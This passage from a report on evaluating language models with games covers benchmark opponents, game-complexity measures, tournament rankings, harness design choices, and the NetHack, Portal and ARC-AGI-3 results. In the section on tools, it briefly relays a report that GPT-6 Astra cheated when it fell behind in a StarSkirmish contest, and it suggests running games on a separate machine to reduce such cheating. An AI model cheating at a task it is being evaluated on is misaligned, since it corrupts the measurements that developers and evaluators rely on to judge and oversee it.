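From 10 rollouts upwards, each tenfold increase roughly halves the models' win rate. The whole range corresponds to about 535 Elo points, so this one setting works like the difficulty levels in Slay the Spire. Alrashed and colleagues also tried Monte Carlo tree search, a more sophisticated method that uses some of its simulations to map out sequences of moves. With so few simulations, it was a weaker opponent than the simple method. Qwen3-235B won 56% to 66% of its games against tree search, compared with 12% to 33% against the simple method.

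More rollouts improve the opponent only until it can identify almost exactly which move is best if both players act randomly from then on. A different move may be best against a good player. The simulations also give the other player a copy of the opponent's hand, so the opponent never infers which cards a model is likely to hold.

Alrashed and colleagues consider their benchmark very far from saturated because the strongest models won only 2% or 3% of games at 1,000 rollouts. A model that wins 2.5% of games needs about 640 more Elo points to win half. The best models gained more than that at Slay the Spire in six months. The models tested here, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3 Mini, date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may have used up much of the headroom.

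An evaluator can make the opponent in gg-bench stronger by choosing a later version of the trained program. But once the opponent is the best version, the evaluator has no example of a player that beats it.

### Five measures of complexity

Shadarevian and colleagues use simulation to measure the game itself. They created 200 random strategies and kept the half that did best against random moves. Simulated games between these simple players give five measures, which they call complexity axes:

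| Axis | What it measures |
|---|---|
| State space | How many different information states players reach in 3,000 random deals, on a logarithmic scale |
| Temporal contingency | How much the best action depends on later play and unseen cards |
| Opponent dependence | How much the comparison between actions changes with the opponent's strategy |
| Information | How much a player gains by taking their own cards into account when planning |
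| Precision | How much a player loses by choosing an action close to the best one |

Temporal contingency turned out to matter most. To calculate it for a decision, the researchers simulate every available action under the same set of possible futures. They then split the variance of the results into three parts: differences between actions that hold on average (V_a), differences between futures that affect all actions alike (V_c), and the interaction between the two (V_ac). The score is

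V_ac / (V_a + V_c + V_ac),

averaged over the decisions in the game. Suppose one action gains 2 chips in half of the futures and loses 2 in the other half, while another always gains nothing. The four results are 2, −2, 0 and 0, and their variance is 2. Neither action is better on average, so V_a is 0. The average result is 1 in the good futures and −1 in the bad ones, so V_c is 1. The interaction accounts for the remaining 1, and the score is ½.

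A game can get a high score even when planning doesn't help. Shadarevian and colleagues give the example of guessing how a hidden coin has landed. The right guess depends entirely on the coin, so the game gets the maximum score of 1, although thinking can't improve the guess.

Fifty of the 2,000 games were selected for the benchmark using an earlier set of six measures that required less computation. Each game added was the one least similar to any already chosen, so the benchmark contains a higher proportion of unusual games than a random sample from the generator would.

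### What the tournament found

Twelve models played 40,412 matches on these 50 games. Nine of them played in April and May 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash joined in September. Each match was a single deal with no memory of earlier ones, and the two models then played the same deal again with the seats swapped. A model's strength is its average margin in chips per game, adjusted for its opponents, with zero as the average of all twelve models. If a player wins 3 chips, the margin is 6, because the opponent loses 3. These are the top six and bottom two, with 95% intervals:

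| Model | All 50 games | Eight hardest games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 (0.52 to 0.94) | +1.52 (0.95 to 2.09) |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 (0.55 to 0.73) | +1.22 (0.88 to 1.57) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.63 (0.42 to 0.84) | +0.74 (−0.23 to 1.55) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 (0.56 to 0.70) | +1.28 (0.96 to 1.59) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 (0.34 to 0.56) | +0.72 (0.28 to 1.20) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 (0.24 to 0.64) | +1.10 (0.58 to 1.64) |
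| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 (−0.64 to −0.47) | −1.22 (−1.62 to −0.83) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 (−2.67 to −2.45) | −4.05 (−4.46 to −3.61) |

The gap between the best and worst model is 3.3 chips across all the games and 5.6 chips on the eight hardest, which is 1.7 times as large. Part of the increase comes from higher stakes. When Shadarevian and colleagues divided each game's results by how widely results vary under random play, the ratio fell to 1.35.

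The ratio also depends on how difficulty is defined. Shadarevian and colleagues ranked the games by a weighted combination of the five axes and chose the weights to bring out differences between the models, so the larger gap on the top games results partly from that choice. As a check, they picked the eight games with the highest temporal contingency, without using any model's results, and the gap was still 1.6 times as large. With equal weights, however, it grew by only about 17%. The gap grows with temporal contingency and state space, while games that score high on precision or opponent dependence tend to be smaller and separate the models less.

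Some of the effect may come from the difficulty of reading long rulebooks rather than from strategy. The rulebooks range from about 8,600 to 39,000 characters, and games with more information states have longer ones. When Shadarevian and colleagues controlled for length, Llama 3.3 70B's performance drop on games with many states shrank by more than half, but the results for temporal contingency hardly changed.

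### Games that are already solved

Shadarevian and colleagues calculated equilibrium strategies for 27 of the 50 games and had ten models play against those strategies. The five frontier models almost broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips per deal, while the three weakest lost 0.88.

They also graded individual decisions by their regret, the number of chips an action gives up compared with the best action if both players follow the equilibrium for the rest of the deal. In Kuhn poker, for example, calling a bet with the Jack loses two chips and folding loses one, so calling has a regret of one chip. In the 24 games where the researchers could calculate regret, 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's decisions had zero regret.

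As in Kuhn poker, a player with zero regret can still be predictable. Shadarevian and colleagues gave the models the same decision ten times wherever the equilibrium mixes several actions, and GPT-6 Astra changed its answer in only 9% of these cases. In these games, an opponent who knew the model's habits at these decisions could win only about 0.02 chips more per deal, provided the model played the rest of the game at equilibrium.

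Playing close to the equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee the best result against weaker players. In the game from seed 4968, the equilibrium strategy often bluffs with a Jack. GPT-6 Astra worked this out and bluffed against Llama 3.3 70B, but Llama called every time, so GPT-6 Astra lost six chips per bluff. On the easiest third of the games, GPT-6 Astra came eighth out of the twelve models.

The models had little chance to notice such habits, since each match was a single deal. In a separate experiment on five solved games, GPT-5.4 played against simple programs. When given a program's full strategy, it did as well as the best possible response. Without that information, its score was 81% of the way from the worst response to the best. Testing whether models can discover an opponent's strategy would need many deals in a row, as in Game Arena's poker.

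### How renewable the benchmark is

Shadarevian and colleagues call their method renewable because an evaluator can draw new and harder games when the current ones saturate. There is good evidence that new games of the same kind can replace old ones. The researchers drew ten new games, predicted each model's strength from the original 50, and recorded the predictions before any match. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 means the same order. Rankings from very small sets are less reliable. When the researchers recalculated the ranking from 12 random games out of the 50, its correlation with the full ranking was usually about 0.94, but in one case in twenty it was below 0.78.

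New games don't help separate the best models if those models find them as easy as the old ones. GPT-6 Astra already has almost nothing to gain against equilibrium play on the solved games. On the eight hardest games, the intervals of the top six models overlap, and Shadarevian and colleagues make no claim about their order. The six strengths range from 0.72 to 1.52, but with intervals this wide, the scores of six equally good models would typically spread over about 0.7 chips by luck alone. More matches would narrow the intervals, particularly for the September models, which faced only three to five opponents each. Gemini 3.8 Flash played only 80 pairs of deals on the hardest games.

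The generator can also produce games larger than these 50, but the evaluator then loses the best standard of comparison, perfect play. Most of the 23 unsolved games are already too large to solve on one machine, and sampling just one of the hardest visits millions of different states. The benchmark has no human results either. On unsolved games, an evaluator can tell which of two models is better, but not how far either is from perfect play. A program trained to beat the leading model, like the one that beat KataGo, could at least reveal weaknesses that other language models don't exploit.

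### Does the ranking hold for other games?

A model could do well on all 50 games because it knows poker. To test this, Shadarevian and colleagues generated ten card games without betting, and the models ranked similarly on these and the original games, with a correlation of 0.83. They then used the same software to build six quite different games: three card games, a board game with hidden territory, a market in which companies compete, and a contract negotiation. Rankings on the individual games correlated with the original ranking at 0.66 to 0.88, and the combined results correlated with it at 0.95.

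Models that are good at one task tend to be good at others, so this agreement might reflect general ability rather than strategic skill. For comparison, the researchers used the text leaderboard of LMArena, where people vote for the better of two replies. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.72 with the combined results on the six games. When the researchers controlled for LMArena scores, the correlation between the original benchmark and the new games was still 0.90.

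The betting games therefore seem to measure something that LMArena misses, though how much is uncertain. With only ten models, the 95% interval for the 0.90 runs from 0.34 to 1.00. LMArena is also a lenient control because it measures which replies people like, and a test of mathematics or programming might explain more of the agreement. A high overall correlation also mostly reflects the large gap between strong and weak models. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in the board game but sixth to eighth in the three card games, so the ranking is a much weaker guide to which leading model will do best at a particular task.

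### What fresh games rule out

No model can have memorised the solution to a newly generated game, but a model may still play it well because its developer trained it on similar games. *Strat-Reasoner* (2026), for example, describes a method that aims to teach a small Qwen model strategic reasoning that carries over to other games, by training it on games such as tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker. Shadarevian and colleagues don't try to exclude such skill, because they want to measure general strategic ability.

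General ability is hard to tell apart from practice on one family of games. A developer with access to a generator could train a model on thousands of its games. Every game in a later test would be new, but the model would have learned the usual parts, the style of the rulebooks and the strategies that tend to work. SmolLM3-3B's improvement in TCG-Bench shows how much such practice can help. An evaluator can check for such training by also testing models on unrelated games. If a model ranks much higher on the generator's games than on the others, its developer may have trained it on that family. Shadarevian and colleagues found no sign that familiarity with poker explains their ranking. Among games of similar complexity, those closest to Kuhn poker reproduced the ranking no better than the rest. A designer could also keep some of the generator's parts secret, as Alrashed and colleagues do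 with their cards, and use them only in the official test.

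## Building the harness

Two evaluators can test the same model at the same game and get very different scores, because the harness determines what the model sees and how much help it gets. In *LLM CHESS*, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini at low effort played 30 games against an opponent that moved at random. In the standard harness, it had to call one tool to see the board, another to list the legal moves and a third to make its move. It scored 73.3%, counting a draw as half a win. When the prompt included the board and the legal moves, and the model only needed a tool to make its move, it scored 96.7%, equivalent to a gain of about 410 Elo points.

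The designer of a harness has seven main choices to make. Each adds a skill to the measurement or removes one, and a bad choice usually leaves traces in the game logs:

| Choice | What the less helpful version also tests | Sign of a bad choice in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| How the state appears | Reading a notation or a screen, asking for missing facts | The model describes a position that isn't on the board |
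| Whether the prompt lists legal moves | Knowing the rules, tracking the pieces | Most losses come from illegal moves |
| What follows an illegal move | Reliability | One slip in notation ends a game |
| What the model remembers | Keeping track of the game without a record | The model goes in circles or asks again for facts it already had |
| Which tools and reference works it has | Calculating and recalling facts without help | The model copies a tool's answer instead of choosing |
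| Whether the game waits | Speed | Replies arrive too late or break off before the move |
| How much strategy the prompt gives | Finding a plan alone | The model follows the advice where it doesn't fit |

### Showing the state

A chess harness can show the position as a picture, as a grid of symbols or in Forsyth-Edwards Notation (FEN), a line of text in which letters stand for pieces and digits for empty squares. In LLM CHESS, o4-mini scored 73.3% with a grid of chess symbols, 88.3% with a grid of letters and 95.0% with FEN. xAI's Grok 3 Mini scored between 61.7% and 63.3% with the same three formats, so testing one model may not show how much the format matters for another. FEN also records which side may still castle, which the grid of symbols doesn't, so the formats differ slightly in content as well as appearance.

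The hardest text format, which Liu and colleagues call "blindfold" play, gives the model only a record of the moves, from which it has to work out where every piece stands. When models weren't given a list of legal moves, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of legal moves fell from 85.5% with FEN to 68.7% blindfold, and Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking's fell from 90.7% to 43.6%. The researchers read the replies and found that Doubao tried to rebuild the board, which became much harder in long games, while GPT-4.1 mostly continued from the last move as if guessing. Blindfold play is a reasonable test of memory but a poor choice for measuring how well a model plans.

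If a model has to ask for information, the benchmark also tests whether the model knows what to ask. In the strategy game Civilization, a rival can win through cultural influence, and an agent that has to request each report separately may never check how close the rival is. The log would then show a defeat with no earlier question about the rival's culture. A harness that included every player's progress in each message would remove this difficulty, but the benchmark would no longer test whether the model knows to check on its rivals, which good human players need to do.

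Showing the model the game as pictures also tests visual recognition and, if the model has to click, mouse control. This suits SpireClimb, which Epoch AI also intends as a test of computer use. If a benchmark is meant to test only strategy, an evaluator can ask the model to describe what it sees before it acts, then compare the description with the game's actual state. If many losing moves follow a wrong description, the score reflects visual recognition more than planning.

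### Listing the legal moves

A list of legal moves means that a model no longer has to know the rules or track the pieces to avoid an illegal move. Liu and colleagues tested models on 1,000 positions with and without such a list. They counted how often the chosen move was legal and how often it was among Stockfish's top three:

| Model | Legal, with list | Legal, without | Top move, with list | Top move, without |
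|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99.6% | 98.0% | 58.7% | 62.0% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 99.8% | 90.7% | 39.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4% | 85.5% | 37.6% | 40.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 82.5% | 32.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5% | 71.6% | 25.9% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.2% | 9.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% |

The list matters most for weak models. Qwen3-8B can hardly play without it, while o3 plays almost as well. Three of the models even found a top move slightly more often without the list. Those differences are small enough to be chance, but a model may also analyse less when it can simply pick from the list.

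In full games, Gemini 2.5 Pro was rated 203 points higher with the list than without it, Doubao 87 and GPT-4.1 63. None of these gaps exceeds its margin of error, and only Gemini's comes close. o3, which played without a list, had the highest rating of any language model in the main table.

LLM CHESS made a similar comparison. Its main text reports that o4-mini improved by 10 points or more when it could no longer ask for the legal moves, but this test also switched the board to FEN, because a player can't work out the legal moves without knowing who may castle. The appendix uses FEN both with and without a list of legal moves. Removing the list lowered o4-mini's score from 95.0% to 86.7%, and Grok 3 Mini's from 63.3% to 36.7%. With 30 games per setting, o4-mini's drop could be luck, but Grok 3 Mini's probably isn't.

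Models may still need a list of legal moves after training. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) reports that two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, made no meaningful progress when researchers trained them on chess without listing the legal moves. If a harness omits the list, models of that size will all score near the bottom.

A list of available moves can also reveal too much. In Dark Hex, a harness that listed only the empty squares would show the model where every hidden stone is. The list has to contain every move that could be legal given what the player knows.

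### After an illegal move

On every turn in Game Arena's chess interface, the model receives the position in FEN, the record of all moves so far and its colour, but no list of legal moves. Its instructions are to play its strongest legal move, reason step by step and end with a move in standard notation. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues include the record as well as FEN partly because some early models read FEN badly but could follow a record of moves. The software accepts moves with small notation errors, such as a missing symbol for check. After an illegal move, the model receives a one-line message that the move was not legal and that it should choose another. The message includes no explanation of the mistake or suggested alternative. The model gets three retries, and a fourth illegal move in a row loses the game.

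In a round-robin between eleven models chosen in February 2026, the best-performing Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average, and GPT-5.2 typically needed well under one. Grok 4, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning and o3 sometimes needed between about 0.5 and 1.7. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five and often more than ten. In games with many retries, only 10% to 20% of the retries came in the first half of the game, perhaps because the models had memorised standard openings. A common mistake was leaving the king in check.

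The number of retries a harness allows can decide whether such errors dominate the results. Suppose a model makes 40 moves per game, and each move it proposes has the same chance of being illegal, whatever happened before:

| Chance that a proposed move is illegal | Retries per game | Games forfeited with no retries | Games forfeited with three retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.2 | 18% | almost none |
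| 5% | 2 | 87% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 10 | almost all | 6% |
| 30% | 17 | almost all | 28% |

Without retries, even a model as reliable as the best Gemini model could forfeit nearly a fifth of its games. With three retries, its rating depends almost entirely on how well it plays. The forfeit rates for weak models are probably too low, because a model that has misread the position may well repeat its mistake. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) reports that 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a Game Arena chess competition came from illegal moves. Its win-loss record alone would have suggested that it was bad at strategy.

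The penalty for an illegal reply matters as much as the number of retries. In chess, a model can lose the game over one. In Game Arena's poker, the software checks or folds for the model, which then loses at most what it has already put into that pot. Game Arena also runs Werewolf, in which eight players talk and vote to find the two secret werewolves among them. A model that keeps sending unreadable replies in Werewolf only loses its turn.

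An error message can help the model. In LLM CHESS, the message after an illegal move includes the position in FEN, even when the model otherwise sees only the grid of symbols, so the model gets a better description of the board after a mistake than before it.

Evaluators should also count illegal moves separately from replies that the software can't use for other reasons. In LLM CHESS, failures to follow the instructions ended 72% of non-reasoning models' games and 24% of reasoning models' games. DeepSeek-R1 lost 60% of its games this way. The researchers then used DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to suggest moves and had GPT-4.1-mini, a weaker player that follows instructions well, write the final answer. Every game then reached a natural end, and the win rate rose well above what either reasoning model had achieved alone, which shows that their failures to follow instructions had hidden some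 of their skill at chess.

### What the model remembers

The current position contains nearly everything a chess player needs, so a harness can fairly leave out the earlier moves, though including them can still help. When LLM CHESS added the move history to its standard harness, Grok 3 Mini's score rose from 61.7% to 75.0%. o4-mini's score rose only from 73.3% to 76.7%, but the share of its moves that were serious blunders fell by almost 10 percentage points. When the prompt already included the board and the legal moves, both models did slightly worse with the history added. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance over 30 games.

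Liu and colleagues added the last ten moves to the prompt for a more practical reason. Without them, many games ended in a draw because the same position came up five times. A log full of repeated positions therefore suggests that the prompt leaves out the model's recent moves, and running more games won't fix that.

In games of hidden information, good players use the record of earlier play. A poker player learns about an opponent from earlier hands, so a harness that erased them would make it impossible to measure adaptation. But a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When the record of a Werewolf game exceeds that limit, Game Arena's software drops the oldest part and keeps the most recent 75%, repeating this if necessary. The model may then lose a remark from the first day that would have exposed a werewolf.

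For games that last hours or days, designers usually let the model keep notes or preserve its earlier reasoning. This choice can greatly change the score. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in a harness that carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning. Long stretches without progress are a reason to check the notes. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that, in a 141-hour Minecraft test, the model began farming after an exploding monster killed its character. A model might do this because it has lost track of its goal or because it has decided to stock up on food, and an evaluator who stores the notes with the game log can find out which.

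### Tools and reference works

The designer of a harness has to decide which work to leave to the model. A calculator removes arithmetic from the test, and a program that searches for good moves removes most of the game. Tom's Hardware's *AI enthusiast builds GPT-6 Astra-powered bot to take on Balatro's Gold Stake* reports that a bot using Python for its calculations repeatedly beat the hardest difficulty of Balatro, a card game about scoring poker hands. This is good evidence of what GPT-6 Astra can do with Python, but not of how well it would estimate the scores on its own.

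Models can also write the tools themselves. Lou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a program that checks whether a move is legal. The software ran each version in the game and reported errors, which the model used to revise the code. This took about 15 rounds for a typical game and 64 for chess. The final programs allowed no illegal moves in test play in any of 145 games. Flash then played with its checker, which rejected illegal moves and prompted Flash for new ones. Across 16 two-player games, Flash won 56% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38%.

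Flash had a checker and Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't, so the result shows only that a weaker model with a good harness can beat a stronger one without it. To find out which model chooses better moves, the researchers would have to give both a checker.

They also had Flash write programs that played 16 single-player games without calling a model. These programs earned an average reward of 0.870 out of 1, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 at high effort, which played the games directly. Running the finished programs cost almost nothing, while the GPT-5.2 runs cost about $640. In this setup, however, the benchmark measured how well a model can program with up to 256 rounds of practice. StarSkirmish measures a similar skill within an hour.

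A model with wide access to the computer can cheat in ways that have nothing to do with playing the game. Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) relays a report that the model cheated when it fell behind in a StarSkirmish contest. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) describes a similar case involving an ordinary program, a bot that won NetHack in 2019 by predicting the game's random numbers. A designer can reduce the risk of cheating by running the game on a separate machine and letting the model send only the inputs that a player could.

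### Whether the game waits

In chess and poker, play pauses until each player acts, up to a time limit. Game Arena allows 60 minutes for a poker action. A real-time game keeps running while the model computes its next move, and a language model may take minutes to decide on a jump that a person makes in a second.

A developer called CozyBlaze solved this problem for Portal, a 3D puzzle game in which the player moves through linked holes in walls and floors. According to Notebookcheck, the game paused while GPT-6 Astra generated a sequence of button presses, then ran in real time while they took effect. The model had no walkthrough. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* puts the cost at $571.

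Pausing the game removes reaction speed from the test but keeps the puzzles and most of the spatial reasoning. The model still had to time its actions within a sequence, but it could plan them without time pressure. The run is therefore good evidence that GPT-6 Astra can solve Portal's puzzles, but it doesn't show whether the model could play at human speed.

In a game that doesn't pause while the model responds, the score depends partly on how busy the developer's servers are. Turn-based benchmarks also need a rule for late replies. LLM CHESS excludes games with timeouts when the opponent moves at random, but counts them when the opponent is a chess engine, on the grounds that a slow reply would also cause trouble in real use. OpenAI's models timed out more often at higher reasoning effort, so counting these games can make a model look worse when it thinks longer.

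Limits on reply length have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues allowed 16,384 tokens (pieces of words) for models that reason before answering and 4,096 for the others. If a model reaches the limit before it finishes reasoning, its reply contains no move, and the log may record this as a formatting error. Evaluators can spot the problem by checking whether the failed replies are all about as long as the limit.

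### Strategy in the prompt

The prompt has to state the objective, because a model could otherwise pursue a different one. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues point out that a chess model might reasonably try to play a friendly or entertaining game, and that a poker model might protect its chips instead of maximising its expected winnings. If every model has the same objective, differences in their results are easier to interpret.

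Advice in the prompt on how to reach the objective can change what a benchmark measures. Game Arena's poker prompt recommends near-equilibrium play and asks models to explain each action with concepts such as pot odds, which compare the cost of a call with the size of the pot. The designers added this request because models in early trials often gave no strategic reasons. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model applies these concepts, and an evaluator can't tell whether the model would have thought of them without the prompt.

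Bad advice in the prompt is worse, as with mage-bench's instruction to play every playable card before passing. If all the models share a strange habit, the evaluator can rerun some games without the sentence that might cause it and see whether the habit disappears.

### NetHack in January and September

NetHack involves most of these choices. The player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon, carry it back to the top and offer it to a god. If the character dies, the player has to start again in a new dungeon. On January 30, 2026, Kenny described a new harness for language models in *Vaguely Aligned*. Kenny tried several models in it and they struggled, but Kenny remained convinced that a model would win once somebody had handcrafted the right interface.

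In September, Kenny let GPT-6 Astra write the harness instead. Kenny wrote none of the code and didn't read it. The harness showed NetHack as terminal text with some added structure. GPT-6 Astra could send several actions at once, use helper programs for tedious tasks and keep its notes in files instead of one very long conversation. It could also consult reference works and the game's source code. The model came close to winning on its first attempt. On its third, it won on September 21, playing a dwarven Valkyrie on a public server for 37,140 turns. As far as Kenny could determine, no language model had won the game before.

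The model and the harness both changed, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra's harness was better than Kenny's. Running GPT-6 Astra in the January harness, and the January models in GPT-6 Astra's, would show how much the model and the harness each contributed. The evaluator could also remove the source code to see how much it had helped.

The win is legitimate even with access to the source code. Ryan and colleagues, who work for the software-testing company Antithesis, write that reading the code is practically a rite of passage for serious human players. But with the source available, the game mainly tests whether a model can apply its knowledge for tens of thousands of turns, and much less whether it can discover the rules. Kenny values NetHack as a test because models can explain its dangers well and then fail to act on what they know.

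Ryan and colleagues are less impressed, describing the wins by earlier bots and by GPT-6 Astra as narrow and dependent on lucky dungeons and easy characters. A Valkyrie is indeed one of the easiest characters to win with, and one win in three attempts is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 1% to 90%. Antithesis's own system finds a winning path within five minutes in nearly 80% of dungeons, but it does so by searching through possible sequences of moves, whereas GPT-6 Astra could not undo its mistakes. Antithesis also sells the tool, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

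### What to hold constant

Evaluators disagree about which harness to use when they compare models. Game Arena gives every model the same minimal harness so that the results reflect the model's abilities and not prompt-writing skill. Anyone can check that the conditions were equal, and evaluators can add a new model without special work.

Even when every model uses the same harness, the choice of harness can favor some models over others. LLM CHESS tested o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini under several identical setups. o4-mini led by 12 points in the standard version, by 2 when the prompt included earlier moves, and by 50 when neither model could ask for the legal moves. The order never changed, but an evaluator could have reported a near-tie or a large lead depending on the harness. If a third model had scored between them, the order might have changed too.

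Another approach is to let each developer supply its own harness. Customers use models with the developer's software around them, so this may better predict their experience. It can also avoid handicapping models whose reasoning would be discarded between turns by a standard harness. But the score then also reflects the developer's engineering, and a company can tune its harness to the benchmark. Small developers and open models may have no team to do this work, which puts them at a disadvantage.

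A third group wants to know what a model can achieve with the best harness anyone can build. This is the right question for someone who needs to know whether a model can do a task at all, and the NetHack win shows that one can win that game. Failure is much harder to interpret, because nobody can prove that a better harness doesn't exist. In January, an observer could have blamed the lack of a win on either the models or the harness.

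Comparisons between models become unreliable when each model has a different harness. In spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro played the first Pokémon games on public streams. Gemini finished its game in May, while Claude got stuck much earlier. But Gemini's harness gave it a text map of explored areas and separate helpers for planning routes and solving boulder puzzles, while Claude had less help of this kind. Joel Z, the independent developer behind Gemini's stream, warned viewers not to treat the run as a benchmark for this reason.

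A minimal harness is the best default for ranking models, provided that the evaluator tests a few variations and reports how much the gaps between models change. A second set of results with a strong harness then shows how much ability the minimal one missed. Another option, suggested by Kenny's experiment, is to give every model the same time and budget to write its own harness. This keeps conditions equal, and the evaluator doesn't have to guess which interface suits which model. However, the ranking then also rewards programming, so a model that plays well but writes poor software would do badly.

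### What a report should disclose

Whichever harness evaluators choose, readers can interpret the results only if they know the details. A report should include:

- the complete prompt, with an example of everything the model saw on one turn;
- any information the harness worked out for the model, such as legal moves, maps or odds;
- the number of retries, the wording of the error message, the final penalty, and the retries and forfeits for each model;
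- what the model could remember, and what the software deleted or summarised when the record became too long;
- every tool and reference work, including access to the internet, the game's files and its source code;
- the limits on time and length, each model's effort setting, whether the game paused, and how late replies affected the score;
- the version of the game, the characters and random seeds, and the number of attempts, including failed ones;
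- the cost per game;
- who built the harness, which models they tried it on, and what they changed as a result.

Designers tend to adjust a harness until the models they are testing stop failing in silly ways, which can favour those models over later ones. LLM CHESS, for instance, left out the move history partly because it had confused some models in early trials. Its appendix includes this explanation, so readers can consider whether the choice still makes sense for newer models.

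Publishing the logs lets other people look for problems that the evaluator missed. Game Arena releases its harness code, prompts and full game records, including the models' explanations where they exist, so outsiders can count the illegal moves or rerun a match with one setting changed.

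## ARC-AGI-3 under different harnesses

The best-documented case of a game benchmark approaching saturation is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. When the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's memory features. The model therefore still had plenty of room to improve in the standard harness but almost none in the other.

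### Games without instructions

In each game, the player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last action or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The grid changes only after an action, so reaction speed doesn't matter.

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers used only ideas that people have without special training, such as objects that persist, symmetry, gravity and characters that pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". The first level of each game is easy and introduces the controls, while later levels require players to combine what they have learned. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both with half the code of two separate programs.

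The foundation published 25 of its 135 games as a demonstration. Official scores come from 55 semi-private games, which the foundation sends to AI companies' servers during a test but doesn't publish. It keeps the other 55 for its own competition.

The private games mostly use different mechanics from the public ones, because models seem to have trained on puzzles like those in the foundation's earlier benchmarks. Those benchmarks used static grid puzzles that represented each colour by a number. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think named the correct colours in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't explain which number stood for which colour. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model had seen many such puzzles in training. Keeping the test puzzles secret is not enough if they closely resemble the public ones, because developers can train on the public puzzles and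 on generated lookalikes.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as significantly harder than the public ones, for people as well as for models, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. Two models' scores fit the paper better. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and 1.5% on the semi-private ones, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% and 7.8%. Both models failed most levels, however, and the order of difficulty might be different for models that finish most games.

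### Testing the games on people and on random play

The foundation paid members of the public to try candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco, where 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidates. They received no instructions, had one attempt at each game and were asked to stop after about 20 minutes. Ten people tried each game the foundation considered for the benchmark, and the foundation accepted a game only if at least two of them independently finished every level.

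The foundation therefore says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that each game can be solved by some ordinary people, though a typical person may still fail many of them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average tester would score 48%.

Programs also played the games with random moves, for up to a million steps, to make sure that a player couldn't get past the first level by luck. The designers set a limit of one random solve per 10,000 tries at a level, but were more lenient about first levels, which are meant to be easy. In the public game ls20, random play solves the first level once in 355 tries.

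### How the score works

The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the testers who finished it. Because some testers gave up earlier, the baseline on late levels reflects the more successful players.

A level's score is the ratio of human to model actions, squared, so a model that needs 20 actions where the human baseline is 10 scores 25%. Without the square it would score 50%, which the designers considered too generous for such an inefficient solution. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The lowest possible score for a finished level is therefore (1/5)², or 4%.

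Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. Suppose a model plays such a game like this:

| Level | Weight | Human actions | Model actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 15 | 30 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 80 | 6.25% |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | stopped at 150 | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 30 | not reached | 0% |

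Its score for the game is (1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 6.25%) / 15, or about 11%, although it finished three of the five levels. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

The paper is inconsistent about the maximum score for a level. Its text gives 115%, but its formula caps the ratio of human to model actions at 1.15 and then squares it, which gives 132%. Either way, a game's total score can't exceed 100%, and a model that finishes only some of the levels can't score more than those levels' share of the weight.

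The difference affects how much a fast level can make up for a slow one. If a model earns the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game, it can still reach 100% with about 20% more actions than the baseline on the last level under the cap in the text, or about 68% more under the cap in the formula. A perfect score therefore doesn't require matching the baseline on every level.

### Why the standard harness was minimal

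At launch, every model received the same short prompt and no tools. The prompt said that the model was playing a game and should win, and that its whole reply would be available to it on the next turn. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that a harness built for these games would partly measure the intelligence of the people who built it.

Before the launch, researchers built harnesses with access to only three of the public games, and the foundation then tested them on all 25. One harness, from Duke University, let the model run Python code to search its record of earlier moves. In a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. In the game BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

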